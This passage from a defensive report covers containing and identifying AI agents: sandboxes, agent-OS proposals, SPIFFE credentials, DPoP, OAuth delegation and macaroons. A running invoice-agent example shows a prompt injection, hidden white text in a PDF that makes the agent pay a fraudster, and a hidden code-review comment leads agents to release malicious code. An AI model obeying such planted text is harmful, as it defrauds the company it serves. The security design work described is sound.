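MXC uses parts like these outside Windows. On Linux, the August preview defaulted to Bubblewrap, a tool built on namespaces, and on macOS it defaulted to Apple's Seatbelt. A company can write one policy for all three systems, but the protection depends on which system enforces the policy.

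Nvidia's OpenShell, a package for running always-on autonomous agents, spares developers some of this assembly. Microsoft says that the Windows version is built on MXC, so the strength of OpenShell's containment there depends largely on the MXC container. Nous Research, the maker of the open-source Hermes Agent, plans to use the two together in its Windows application. Linux users have confined programs without MXC for years, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company has a product that depends on MXC, said of it at Microsoft's October event, "Without it, nonstarter", as Millward reports.

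### Proposals for an agent operating system

An ordinary operating system treats an agent as a process that requests files and connections. Some researchers want a layer that also tracks the agent's task, the source of its information and the authority behind its actions. Sharma and Shah, who also proposed making agents principals, divide such a system into a model that proposes actions, a policy component that decides which to allow, and an execution component that carries out the approved ones with the fewest rights possible.

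The design treats the model as untrusted throughout. The model's output can change a file or call a service only after passing checks that always give the same answer to the same request. The policy component refuses ambiguous requests. The design does not require a new kernel, since its three parts could run as ordinary services on Linux or Windows and use the isolation those systems already have.

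In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue for a mandatory layer between agents and the ordinary kernel. They object that many existing safeguards run inside the same process as the agent, so an attacker who takes over the process may be able to switch them off. Safeguards that inspect only a tool's inputs can also fail, because the inputs may look harmless while the tool starts a child process that does something else.

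AgentKernel would monitor every process that a tool starts, directly or indirectly. It would also use eBPF to place checks inside the Linux kernel that compare what those processes do with what the agent had permission to do. Other parts of the design give agents cryptographic identities, label incoming text by its level of trust, and keep those labels when the agent stores the text in memory.

Zou and colleagues illustrate the labels with a team of software agents. An attacker hides an instruction in a comment on a proposed code change. One agent reads the comment and files a summary, and a second agent later treats the summary as trusted and releases malicious code. With labels, the summary would still count as untrusted when the second agent retrieved it.

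The argument about shared processes is persuasive, but there is little evidence for the whole design. Zou and colleagues call their boundary "non-bypassable", yet the contributions they list are a diagnosis, an architecture, a security analysis and a comparison with other systems. Sharma and Shah list definitions, designs and criteria for evaluating future systems. Neither list includes measurements of how many attacks the system blocks or how much it slows an agent down.

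Two narrower research systems, AgentBound and CSAgent, are closer to something a company could try. AgentBound restricts MCP servers, the programs through which many agents reach tools and data. It gives each server a list of permissions, like those of an Android app, and enforces it without changing the server. In tests by its developers, it blocked most threats from several malicious servers and added negligible delay. CSAgent is for agents that operate a computer through commands, programming interfaces or the screen. Developers write rules in advance about which actions suit which user requests and circumstances, and a service in the operating system applies them.

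### Whether an operating system can judge intent

Sharma and Shah want systems to be able to enforce intent, and Zou and colleagues call for services that understand what an agent intends. An ordinary kernel cannot do this, as Zou and colleagues explain. A malicious instruction in a tool's reply is well-formed data and breaks no rule about system calls. When the invoice agent pays the fraudster, the kernel handles an encrypted connection to the payment system, just as it does for the day's other 39 payments.

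Rules like CSAgent's should help when an agent strays from its task, for example by opening the payroll when it is meant to be reading a purchase order. They help much less when the harmful action is the kind the user asked for. If the agent's task is to pay invoices, an extra layer that compares the proposed payment with the task would find that they match, even if the payment is harmful.

The layer could instead ask a second language model whether the payment looks suspicious. That model might well notice the change of bank account, but the fraudster's text could mislead it too. Sharma and Shah therefore keep such classifiers outside the trusted core of their system. The core would reliably carry out the classifier's verdict, even if the verdict were wrong.

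Labels on data are more promising. If the system marks everything from the PDF as untrusted, a rule could refuse any payment to an account number that carries the mark. The rule cannot refuse all marked data, because the amount and the invoice number also come from the PDF, and the agent would pay none of the 40 invoices. Somebody at the company has to decide that amounts may come from an invoice but bank details must come from the supplier's record. The system can enforce that decision without having to infer anyone's intentions. So the claim seems right if it means that an operating system can enforce limits that people derive from their intentions, but nobody behind these proposals has shown that an operating system can recognise a bad intention by itself.

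### Signal's objection

The leaders of Signal, the encrypted messaging app, object to building agents into operating systems at all. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, argued this at the SXSW conference in March 2025, using the example of an agent that finds a concert, books tickets and tells the user's friends. Such an agent would need access to the user's browser, payment card, calendar and messages, and almost full control of the system. She said this threatened the "blood-brain barrier" between applications and the operating system.

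Encryption protects a message on its way between two devices, but the receiving app has to show it in plain text. An agent that can read the screen or operate the app can read the message too. If the agent's model runs in a data centre, the text may also leave the device.

Two months later, Signal acted on a related worry and made its Windows app block screenshots by default, because Microsoft's Recall feature regularly saved pictures of the screen. Signal acknowledged that the block could interfere with accessibility tools such as screen readers, and complained that Microsoft had given app developers no better way to keep their content out of Recall.

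Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* also warns that, without the right platform controls, agents' activity can become difficult to attribute, contain or govern. But the company concludes that the operating system is the right place for those controls. Its agent accounts answer part of the objection by showing that a built-in agent doesn't need nearly full control of the computer. An agent in the 2025 workspace works on a separate desktop and has only limited access to the user's profile, and Signal's message database is not in any of the six shared folders.

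The answer fails once the user wants the agent to send a Signal message. The user then has to give the agent access to the app, which exposes everyone else in the conversation without their consent. An agent that runs in the user's own session without a container may be able to read the messages even when its task doesn't involve them. Whittaker's argument is therefore much stronger against agents that handle a person's whole digital life than against an agent that only pays invoices.

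### A configuration for the invoice agent

The invoice agent needs very little of what is on an employee's computer, and it opens files from strangers 40 times a day, so the company should keep it off the finance manager's PC. A dedicated virtual machine would be suitable, either on the company's own server or in the cloud.

The agent runs there under its own account, without administrator rights. It can read the purchase orders and supplier records but not change them, and it can write to one working folder. A proxy lets it reach the mail service, the payment system and the service that hosts its model, and blocks every other address. The payroll and the manager's own files are not on the machine.

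The PDF subagent needs tighter limits. The program that opens the attachment runs in a sandbox with one read-only file, no network connection and 30 seconds to return the text. If the subagent needs a hosted model to interpret the text, a program outside the sandbox can make that call. The company deletes the sandbox after each PDF and starts a new one. Even if each new sandbox took a minute to start, this would add only 40 minutes of waiting spread over the day, which suppliers would hardly notice.

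A sandbox inside the virtual machine shares that machine's kernel, so a malicious PDF could exploit a kernel flaw to escape the sandbox and reach the agent's connection to the payment system. A company can guard against this by opening the PDFs in a second virtual machine, but must then maintain another system. In either case, the program that opens the PDFs cannot reach the payment credential.

Before the agent handles real money, an administrator should log on to its account and try to open a file outside its folders, visit an unlisted website and edit the sandbox's policy. All three attempts should fail, and the administrator should repeat them after each major update. If the sandbox cannot start, the agent should leave the invoices for a clerk instead of opening them outside the sandbox.

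The sandbox would still pass on the fraudster's white text, because it is supposed to return whatever text the PDF contains. The read-only supplier record could stop the €1,900 payment, provided the payment system accepts only the bank accounts listed there.

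## Issuing credentials and proving which agent is asking

The invoice agent now has an identity, a sponsor and a virtual machine to run on. But the payment system receives only a network request to pay €1,900. Before it can apply the agent's limits, it has to verify that the request comes from the invoice agent, so the agent needs a credential.

### What the credential should identify

A credential for "the invoice agent" could identify the software, which a company might run in several copies, or a single copy, such as the one that started at nine this morning. It could also identify the model behind the agent, the company that deploys it or the person it works for.

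The OAuth and WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) working groups met at the IETF's 127th meeting, in San Francisco in November 2026, for the session on the difference between software and its running copies. In this field, a workload is any running piece of software. OAuth is a standard that lets a user give a program access to a service without sharing a password, and it gives each program a client identifier. Flanagan reports that the session examined the assumptions behind these identifiers.

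Two copies of the invoice agent can behave differently because they have read different mail. If a malicious PDF misleads one copy, the company will want to stop that copy and leave the others working, which is much easier if each copy has its own credential.

Flanagan gives the example of an agent that creates a subagent for part of a task, and asks what information a service needs about the subagent. The answer depends on the service. The company's document store should be able to identify the caller as the PDF subagent, so that it can restrict the caller to one file. An outside service that converts images to text may only need to identify which company to bill. The subagent should never contact the payment system, so its credential should not work there.

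The credential should also carry the model version, as an attribute separate from the agent's name. If the version were part of the name, each upgrade would create a new principal, and an administrator would have to grant all its rights again. The deployer's name can come from whoever signs the credential. When the agent acts for a particular person, the credential should name both the agent and the user, because naming only the user amounts to impersonation.

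The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project, takes a similar approach in *Agentic Identity and Access Management*, which it approved in March 2026. Contributors to the paper include staff of Google, Amazon, IBM and Cisco. The paper treats the model version, the code and the set of tools as attributes that a service can check before it allows an action. It also describes three possible scopes for an identity: one model version, one function within a larger system, or one running instance.

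The paper's opening summary proposes a short-lived identity for each agent, but a later part recommends one that lasts for the agent's whole life. Both recommendations can be followed if the company keeps a lasting record of the invoice agent and gives each running copy a short-lived identity linked to that record.

### From registration to retirement

The first step is to register the agent. The Coalition for Secure AI proposes a registry that stores each agent's identifier, version, owner and risk level, whether it is active, and which running copies may use its name. In the invoice agent's record, the owner field would name the finance manager as sponsor.

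How carefully a company checks a new agent should depend on what the agent can do. Spruce Systems (2026), a digital identity company, suggested to NIST that agents have assurance levels modelled on those NIST already uses for people. A tool that answers questions about office hours could then register with little evidence, while one that makes payments would need much more. Spruce Systems also suggested that the organisation that owns the agents manage their keys centrally.

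The next step is attestation, which provides evidence that the agent is the program it is supposed to be and is running where it is supposed to run. In the coalition's strictest version, the agent's code runs in a protected area of the processor and generates a public and private key pair there. The processor signs a statement tying the public key to a measurement of the code. An attestation service checks the statement and issues a short-lived credential for that key.

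Not every agent can run on such hardware. The IETF's *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), a draft design for a network of competing registrars, would give the highest trust tier to agents with hardware security and let software-only agents join at a lower one. When a company rents a model, attestation covers only the program that calls it, so the company has to trust the provider about which model answers.

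The agent then receives its credentials. The coalition's worked example is also an invoice agent, which gets three separate credentials for reading invoices, reading purchase orders and making limited payments. Someone who steals the credential for reading invoices therefore cannot use it to pay anyone. The coalition proposes that a secrets manager deliver the credentials when the agent starts, rather than storing them in the installation files, where anyone who obtained a copy could read them.

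Renewal replaces each credential before it expires, with a short overlap so that a payment in progress does not fail. Renewal is also a chance to repeat the attestation. When the company retires the agent, it should cancel the agent's credentials, erase its private keys, withdraw any rights it passed to subagents and mark its registry entry as retired. The company should keep the logs, because a supplier may complain about a payment months later.

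The coalition tells organisations to eliminate shared accounts as soon as they introduce agents, but one of its own patterns is a "crew" of collaborating agents that share a service account. If the invoice agent and its PDF subagent formed a crew, the subagent could present the identity used to make payments.

A large organisation may not have a single registry. In August 2026, the US government had no unified system for establishing agents' identities across its agencies, according to the intelligence official Doug Cossa, cited in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

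### How SPIFFE and SPIRE issue a credential

Issuing short-lived credentials raises an old problem. A program usually has to present one secret to get its others, and somebody has to store that first secret where the program can read it. Anyone who steals the first secret can use it to get the others.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a set of standards that avoids this. It defines a form of name for a workload, which combines the organisation's domain with a path such as "agents/invoice-agent". It also defines the credential that carries the name, and a local connection through which a workload can collect the credential without a password. SPIRE is the reference software that implements these standards. With SPIRE, the invoice agent would get its credential as follows:

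1. An administrator creates an entry for the agent on the SPIRE server. The entry contains the agent's name, the machine it may run on, and properties that its process must have, such as a user ID, a program file or a container image.
2. A small helper program starts on the agent's virtual machine. (SPIRE calls the helper an agent, although it contains no language model.) The helper proves which machine it is on, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider, and the server checks the proof.
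3. The server sends the helper the entries for that machine. The helper creates a pair of keys for the invoice agent, and the server signs a certificate that binds the public key to the agent's name.
4. The invoice agent starts and asks the helper for its identity over the local connection.
5. The helper asks the kernel which process is calling and looks up its properties. If they match the entry, the helper passes the agent its certificate and private key.
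6. The agent connects to the payment system and proves that it holds the private key. The payment system checks that the certificate comes from a SPIRE server the company trusts.
7. The helper replaces the certificate well before it expires. By default, a certificate lasts one hour.

The kernel and the cloud provider supply evidence of the agent's identity, so the agent doesn't need an initial password, and its installation files contain nothing a thief could present to the server. NIST lists SPIFFE among the existing mechanisms for identifying agents in companies. Lombardo notes in *Assembly Required* that companies were already using SPIFFE in production to identify conventional services when standards groups began working on AI agents.

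SPIRE's check is only as precise as the properties in the entry. If the entry lists just a user ID, every program under that account can collect the same certificate. A PDF subagent running under the invoice agent's account could obtain the identity used to make payments. Checking the program file may not help much, because many agents are scripts that run inside a general-purpose program such as Python. The file's fingerprint would match Python whatever the script did, and it would not cover the agent's instructions. It is better to check a container image that includes the script.

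Attestation does not detect prompt injection. After the invoice agent reads the fraudster's white text, it is still the same program running on the same machine under the same account, so SPIRE will correctly renew its certificate.

Whoever controls the SPIRE server can issue a certificate in any agent's name. A commenter on NIST's August post from Hushmesh, a company working on an alternative, made the broader point that an agent inherits the weaknesses of the organisation behind it, including its operators and key management. Every service that accepts the agent's credential relies on those operators and that key management too. This matters less inside one company, which has to trust its own administrators anyway.

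### Bearer tokens and proof of possession

Many online services accept a simpler credential, the bearer token. The agent sends the token with each request, and the service checks that the token is genuine and still valid, but not who sent it. Static API keys, the long strings of characters that services issue to programmers, work in much the same way. As NIST explains, neither proves the sender's identity, so any person or program that obtains one can use it.

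NIST adds that people often leave these credentials unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. Agents make this habit more dangerous, because reading files and summarising logs is part of their work. An agent that finds a key may copy it into a message or a prompt even if no attacker is involved.

Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an extension of OAuth, ties a token to a private key. The agent generates a key pair. When it asks for a token, it signs a short statement with the private key and includes the public key. The issuing server puts a fingerprint of that public key into the token.

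For each later request, the agent signs a new statement containing the time, a unique number, the request type, the destination address and a fingerprint of the token. The service checks the signature and confirms that the signing key matches the key fingerprint in the token. A thief who finds the token in a log cannot produce the signature. Copying an old statement as well is of little use, because it fits only one address and request type, and the service can refuse old or repeated statements.

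DPoP is a good defence against leaked tokens if the service supports it and rejects tokens sent without a signature. It is weak against a compromised machine, because an attacker who takes over the agent's virtual machine may copy the private key or, if special hardware prevents copying, use the hardware to sign requests for as long as the break-in lasts.

### How long a stolen credential works

Suppose the payment system issues the invoice agent a key that lasts 90 days, and a thief is equally likely to steal it at any point in that time. On average, the key has 45 days left when it is stolen. A token that lasts ten minutes has five minutes left on average, which reduces the average exposure by a factor of almost 13,000.

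The possible loss falls by much less, only a factor of 45. With the 90-day key, the thief could pay out the daily limit of €20,000 for 45 days, or €900,000 in total, if nobody noticed. With the ten-minute token, the thief could still take a full day's €20,000, because a program can make ten payments of €2,000 in five minutes. Reducing the loss further requires a lower payment limit.

The average of five minutes also depends on how the theft happens. A token found in last week's log has already expired, while malicious software that copies each new token as it arrives can use it for the full ten minutes.

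An agent that uses ten-minute access tokens around the clock needs 144 of them a day, and it must present a credential to get each one. In OAuth this is often a refresh token, a longer-lived credential used only to obtain new access tokens. A thief who copies a refresh token that lasts 90 days can also use it to get new access tokens until it expires, 45 days later on average, which removes the benefit of making the access tokens short-lived.

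| What the thief has | How long it works on average | Possible loss at €20,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| A 90-day key | 45 days | €900,000 |
| A ten-minute token | 5 minutes | €20,000 |
| A ten-minute token and a 90-day refresh token | 45 days | €900,000 |
| A ten-minute token tied to a private key the thief lacks | No time | Nothing |

A company can protect the renewal step by tying the refresh token to a private key as well. The server can also replace the refresh token after each use, and cancel the whole series if an old one reappears. If the thief renews first, the real agent will present an old refresh token within ten minutes, and the server will cancel the series. The real agent then loses access too. This can also happen without a theft, if the server's reply is lost on the network and the agent tries again with its old token.

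With SPIRE, a thief who steals an agent's certificate cannot renew it from elsewhere, because renewal depends on the process and the machine rather than on a secret that can be copied. An attacker inside the agent's process can still keep requesting certificates until the attacker is removed.

Very short-lived credentials make an agent depend on the issuing server being available. If the server goes down, the invoice agent stops paying within ten minutes. That is acceptable for invoices, which can usually wait a few hours, but the company might choose longer-lived credentials for an agent that monitors a factory.

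### Keeping the secret away from the agent

Some services, such as the company's bank, still offer only long-lived keys instead of ten-minute tokens. The company can keep the bank's key where the agent cannot reach it.

An intermediary sits between the agent and the bank. The agent sends it a payment request with the agent's own short-lived credential. The intermediary checks which agent is asking and whether the policy allows the payment. It then takes the key for the bank from a store that the agent cannot read, adds it to the request and sends the request on. The agent gets back only the result. Because the agent never has the key, it cannot reveal it even if a malicious PDF instructs it to.

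Many agents use a similar but weaker arrangement, keeping the key in the program that surrounds the model so that it never appears in the text the model receives. This works until the agent gets a tool for reading files or running commands, which it could use to open the configuration file that contains the key. The intermediary should therefore run under a different account from the agent or, better, on a different machine.

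Agent Security Index's *Agent identity & authorization* (2026), a product directory, lists 16 tools for managing agents' identities and access. One of them, Aembit, keeps the credentials for other services out of the agent. Since October 2026, Aembit has also covered employees' personal agents, giving each agent its own identity tied to the employee. Agent Security Index checks the entries against vendors' websites and other public sources, but its own lab results for these products are pending, so a listing is not evidence that a product withstands attack.

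The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a stricter form of the arrangement where the services support it. A gateway accepts the agent's credential, checks the request and passes on a new, narrower credential instead of the original. If the gateway for a highly capable agent fails, the agent must stop or hand over to a person, because attackers would have a reason to break a gateway that let requests through unchecked when it failed.

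An agent that lacks a key may also ask a person for one. MCP, the common protocol for connecting agents to tools, has a feature called elicitation for requesting more information from the user during a task. NIST warns that this feature could also collect passwords, and MCP's specification advises against using it for sensitive information. Staff should know that the invoice agent will never legitimately ask them for a password.

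An intermediary that holds many credentials is an attractive target. Drift, Salesloft's chat assistant for business websites, held OAuth tokens for its customers' accounts with other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Attackers stole the tokens and used them between 8 and 18 August 2025 to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat researchers said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

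Salesloft later traced the theft to its own systems. The attackers had access to its GitHub account, where it kept source code, between March and June 2025. They then reached Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. They did not need to trick the chat assistant or learn any customer's password. They also searched the copied records for more credentials. Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen data and replaced them.

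Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's access tokens and refresh tokens on 20 August. Access tokens that expired sooner would have done little on their own, because the thieves also held the refresh tokens. DPoP would have helped only if the attackers could not reach the private keys. Okta, an identity company that the attackers also targeted, reported that the stolen token failed because of a simpler measure, which was to accept connections only from listed network addresses. The company with the invoice agent could ask its bank for the same restriction, so that the payment key works only from the intermediary's address.

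### Where the standards stand

SPIFFE, OAuth and DPoP are established, and companies can use them now, but standards written specifically for AI agents are still drafts.

The most prominent proposal is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), who work for companies including Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI and Okta. It treats an agent as a workload and describes how to combine WIMSE and OAuth to identify the agent and control what it can access, without defining a new protocol. According to SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*, a vendor's summary, the March 2026 version called static API keys "an antipattern for agent identity" and required each agent to have exactly one WIMSE identifier, which could be a SPIFFE name.

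That headline overstates the draft's authority. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and in March this one expressed only its authors' views. The WIMSE working group has since adopted it, and by 9 September 2026 a version under the group's name had replaced it. The group will now work on the text, but adoption does not mean the IETF has approved it. The July version was also "informational", a category for advice that does not set a standard.

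Other drafts may go no further. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026), written by two Huawei authors, proposed independent identities and credential management for agents. That version was due to expire on 1 September. Drafts lapse after six months unless somebody renews them.

WIMSE is also still working on its basic parts. One draft defines a credential, either a certificate or a signed token, that binds a key to a workload's identity. A second defines a proof that the workload holds that key, much as DPoP does. According to the IETF's notes from its July meeting, feedback on the credential draft concerned details, and its authors planned to finish it before the November meeting in San Francisco.

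NIST's work is at the stage of advice and consultation. For its project on agent identity, NIST is considering standards including SPIFFE, SPIRE, OAuth and MCP, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Booth and three colleagues published design tenets on 27 October as one of several planned resources, which also include an online hub and formal publications. Separately, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on 15 September to help organisations avoid exposing people's or programs' tokens to attackers.

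A company that needs an invoice agent this year can build one without waiting for these drafts. It can issue certificates with SPIRE, use DPoP where a service supports it and put an intermediary in front of services that do not. No IETF standard for agents exists yet, so if a vendor advertises compliance with one, the company should ask which draft and version the vendor means.

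## Delegating authority to an agent and from one agent to another

The invoice agent's certificate proves which program is requesting a payment, but not whom it is acting for. The agent may be acting for the finance manager, or for an employee who has no right to spend the company's money. The agent also passes on authority each time it gives its subagent a PDF.

### Two tokens for one payment

Suppose the finance manager asks the agent to pay invoices on the manager's behalf. The agent could present this token to the payment system:

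```
{ "aud": "payment-system",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "sub": "finance-manager" }
```

Or it could present this one:

```
{ "aud": "payment-system",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "sub": "finance-manager",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" } }
```

The "aud" field (audience) identifies the service that should accept the token, and "scope" lists what the holder may do there. The top-level "sub" field (subject) identifies the person whose authority the token carries. An agent that uses the first token impersonates the manager, because the payment system receives only the manager's name. The second token adds an "act" field (actor) that identifies the agent. This is delegation, which passes on part of one party's authority while keeping both parties identifiable. The payment system can then apply the agent's own €2,000 limit and log both names.

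*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can get either kind of token. The agent sends a token that represents the manager to the authorization server, which issues access tokens. To request delegation, the agent also sends a token that represents itself. Without this second token, the result can only be impersonation. Even with it, the server may leave the agent's name out of the token it issues, so a company should check the tokens its server issues. The manager's token can also contain a "may_act" field that identifies who may act for the manager, which lets the server refuse any other agent.

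Impersonation can be useful with an old payment system that recognises only employees' names. The authorization server can still limit the token to one use or a few minutes, but whatever the limits, the log will attribute the agent's payment to the manager.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) argues that a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has permission for the action. The second token above covers the last two. It suggests the first but doesn't prove it, because an "act" field can also identify a person, as in an example by Jones and colleagues where the actor is an administrator.

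South and colleagues therefore propose adding details about the agent, including its limitations, to OAuth credentials. They describe an agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with a doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it every patient record, including a video assessment that the agent cannot process. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the credential had stated that the agent handles only text, the portal could have flagged the video for human review.

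That would work only if services read such details and act on them. The paper's stated contributions are a framework, a method for turning plain-language permissions into access rules, example uses and a legal analysis. They do not include an experiment.

### How an agent gets a token through MCP

MCP uses OAuth for agents that connect to tools over the web. Suppose the company's accounting system has an MCP server. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the specification of July 2026, the agent connects as follows:

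1. The agent's client software sends the MCP server a request without a token. The server refuses it and replies with the address of a document about its requirements, and preferably with the scopes the agent needs.
2. The client reads the document to find the right authorization server, then looks up how to use that server.
3. The client identifies itself, for example with a web address where the authorization server can read about it.
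4. The client generates a random secret and opens the manager's browser at the authorization server. It sends along a fingerprint of the secret, the scopes it wants and the address of the MCP server.
5. The manager logs in and approves the request. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a temporary code.
6. The client checks the authorization server's name, if the reply includes it, and then exchanges the code and the original secret for an access token. Someone who intercepted only the code could not do this.
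7. The client sends the access token with every request, and the MCP server checks that the token is meant for it.

MCP requires a server to reject tokens meant for other services and forbids it to pass on the tokens it receives. If the accounting server needs data from the company's bank, it has to get a separate token for the bank, for example through token exchange.

MCP leaves a lot to whoever installs it. Authorization is optional, and servers that communicate with the agent locally are supposed to take their credentials from the environment (the settings a program receives when it starts). The steps above also don't require an "act" field, so a company that wants both names in its log has to arrange this with its authorization server.

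An agent's access also tends to grow during a task. If a token lacks a scope, the MCP server can reply with the scope that the operation requires. The client should then request that scope together with all the scopes it requested earlier. An invoice agent that starts by reading invoices, then needs purchase orders and finally makes a payment can end up with one token for all three. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, says this clarification helps agents with long tasks. The agent keeps the access it still needs, but a token stolen late in the task gives the thief more access than one stolen at the start.

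*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) objects that MCP gives callers full use of a tool, with no built-in way to restrict them to reading. This objection looks too strong, because the July specification's examples have separate scopes for reading and writing files. But the protocol doesn't define what a scope means. If the accounting system offers only a "payments" scope, MCP cannot limit it to payments up to €2,000.

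### What Agent2Agent leaves open

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google, lets agents from different vendors find each other and share work. An agent publishes a card that lists what it can do and what it charges. Another agent can then send it a task and receive updates, such as a notice that the task is blocked.

Tomašev and his co-authors, who work at Google DeepMind, say A2A's designers focused more on coordination than on protection against hostile agents. When the agent doing a task marks it as completed, the protocol accepts this without further verification. It has no standard place for a chain of signatures showing who delegated what to whom, and no structured way to agree on scope, cost and liability before work starts.

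If the invoice agent hired an outside agent to translate a Polish invoice, it would have to put a condition such as "do not keep a copy" in ordinary text. The translator might comply, but the protocol would not enforce the condition. South and colleagues add that agents need to authenticate each other, since an impostor could otherwise pose as a hospital and submit claims to an insurer's agent.

### Effective authority as an intersection

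An agent that acts for a user should be able to do something only if four conditions all hold. The user may do it, the user has granted it to the agent, the agent may hold that right, and the organisation allows agents to use it. In set notation, the agent's effective authority is:

E = U ∩ G ∩ A ∩ O

Here U is what the user may do, G is what the user granted, A is what the agent may hold and O is what the organisation allows. For a numerical limit, the intersection is the smallest of the four numbers. The invoice agent's authority might work out like this:

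| Action | Manager may (U) | Manager granted (G) | Agent may hold (A) | Company allows agents (O) | Result (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a supplier | Up to €50,000 | Up to €5,000 | Up to €2,000 | Up to €10,000 | Up to €2,000 |
| Read purchase orders | All except the legal department's | All | All | All | All except the legal department's |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes | Yes, by mistake | No | No | No |
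| Read the payroll | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The row for bank details shows why the manager's consent is not enough. A busy manager may click through a screen that asks for too much, and the agent's own limits then block the excess access. In the row for purchase orders, the manager's permissions limit the agent instead. The agent's account can read every order, but when it works for this manager it must leave out the legal department's. Otherwise the manager could read those orders by asking the agent about them, which would make the agent a confused deputy.

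The same rule applies when the invoice agent calls its PDF subagent, except that the invoice agent's effective authority takes the place of the user's. The invoice agent can read all 40 of the day's invoices, and it gives the subagent access to one of them for 30 seconds. The subagent may hold only the right to read files, and the company bars it from the network. The subagent can therefore read one file for 30 seconds.

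Since each step can only remove rights, no subagent can have more authority than the agent that called it. This narrowing is called attenuation. If a malicious email persuades the invoice agent to pass its right to make payments to the subagent, the grant has no effect, because the subagent is allowed only to read files. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest separate rules for which permissions an agent may pass on, because an agent that can use a right well may be a poor judge of who else should have it.

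The full rule applies only when an agent acts for a user. If the invoice agent runs every night under the company's own authority, with the manager only as its sponsor, U and G no longer apply and its authority is A ∩ O. This is convenient because payments continue when the manager is on leave. But if an employee messages the agent to ask it to pay an invoice, the system has to include that employee's rights in the calculation.

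*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes a way to add such a rule to existing permission systems. The design builds on Google's Zanzibar, which stores permissions as relationships, such as "this person owns this file". A delegation becomes another relationship, with conditions such as "expires in 10 seconds" or "valid only on secure hardware". When an agent asks for a file, the system checks the delegation as well as the company's existing rules, which stay unchanged.

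Ibrahim and Li compare a delegation to a contract whose terms the system evaluates at each request. They object to OAuth mainly because a token's contents are fixed once the server has issued it. If the manager loses access to some purchase orders at noon, a token issued at 11:55 may still carry the old right, whereas a fresh check would refuse the agent immediately. But their design makes every request depend on a permission system that is running and up to date. They support it with formal proofs and with benchmarks of its performance on large synthetic permission models. The benchmarks cannot show whether administrators in a real company would write sensible delegations.

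### Restrictions that a holder cannot remove

With token exchange, an agent has to contact the authorization server each time it wants a narrower token for a subagent. A macaroon is a token that its holder can narrow without contacting anyone. Tomašev and colleagues propose using macaroons, or a similar format called Biscuits, for delegation between agents. In their example, a token for a cloud drive gives read-only access to a single project folder.

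Macaroons depend on a function called HMAC, which takes a key and a message and produces a short code. Without the key, nobody can practically produce the right code for a new message or work out the key from the code.

Suppose the document store has a secret key K. It creates a macaroon for the invoice agent with two restrictions, and the invoice agent adds two more before passing it to the PDF subagent. Each new restriction is signed with the previous signature as the key:

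```
s(0) = HMAC(K,    "document access 88")
s(1) = HMAC(s(0), "operation = read")
s(2) = HMAC(s(1), "folder = incoming invoices")
s(3) = HMAC(s(2), "file = 1017.pdf")
s(4) = HMAC(s(3), "expires at 09:14:30")
```

The general rule is s(i+1) = HMAC(s(i), restriction). The invoice agent receives the identifier "document access 88", the first two restrictions and s(2), from which it can compute s(3) and s(4) itself. The subagent receives the identifier, all four restrictions and s(4), but none of the earlier signatures.

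When the subagent asks for the file, the document store recomputes the whole chain from K. If the result equals s(4), the list of restrictions is intact, and the store checks that the request satisfies all of them.

Suppose a malicious PDF takes over the subagent and makes it try to remove the expiry time. Without the expiry time, the macaroon has only the first three restrictions and needs the signature s(3). The subagent has s(4), and it would have to reverse HMAC to get s(3) from that. If it deletes the expiry time and keeps s(4), the store will compute s(3), find that the signatures don't match and refuse the request. Changing "1017.pdf" to another file name fails for the same reason.

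The subagent can still add a restriction, because it needs only s(4) to compute s(5). Adding "folder = payroll" would not give it access to any more files, because a request would then have to satisfy both folder restrictions, and no file is in both folders.

This protects the document store against the subagent but not against the invoice agent, which still has s(2) and can use its broader macaroon. It also fails if the invoice agent leaves a copy of that macaroon where the subagent can read it. A macaroon on its own is a bearer token, so anyone who steals it can use it within its restrictions. Its signatures also do not show who added each restriction.

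A limit on total spending is harder to enforce than a limit on each payment. Suppose an agent has a macaroon for payments of up to €5,000 in total and gives copies to four subagents. If the payment system counts each copy separately, the four can spend €20,000. The system has to keep a running total of all payments under the original identifier, because it can't tell from a macaroon's signature how much has already been spent.

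### Describing a payment and keeping the description

An OAuth scope is usually a short label such as "payments:create". Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), an OAuth extension, let a program request more specific permission. The invoice agent could request permission to pay €1,240 to supplier 4471 for invoice 1017. The authorization server can compare these details with the purchase order before it issues a token, and the payment system can refuse any payment that differs from them. The two systems have to agree beforehand on what the fields mean, and the payment system has to enforce the approved details.

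A detailed token helps only if the company's internal services pass its details along. The payment system might call a currency service, which calls an accounts service, which instructs the bank. If each one calls the next under its own name, the accounts service receives a request that identifies the currency service but not the manager, the agent or the invoice.

Transaction tokens address this problem by carrying the identities of the user and the software, along with the context of the authorization, through the whole chain of calls within a trusted domain (Kasselman, *Transaction Tokens*, draft of July 2026). With such a token, the accounts service could determine that it was handling invoice 1017 for the finance manager. The trusted domain here is the company's own systems, so the token would not help an outside translation agent.

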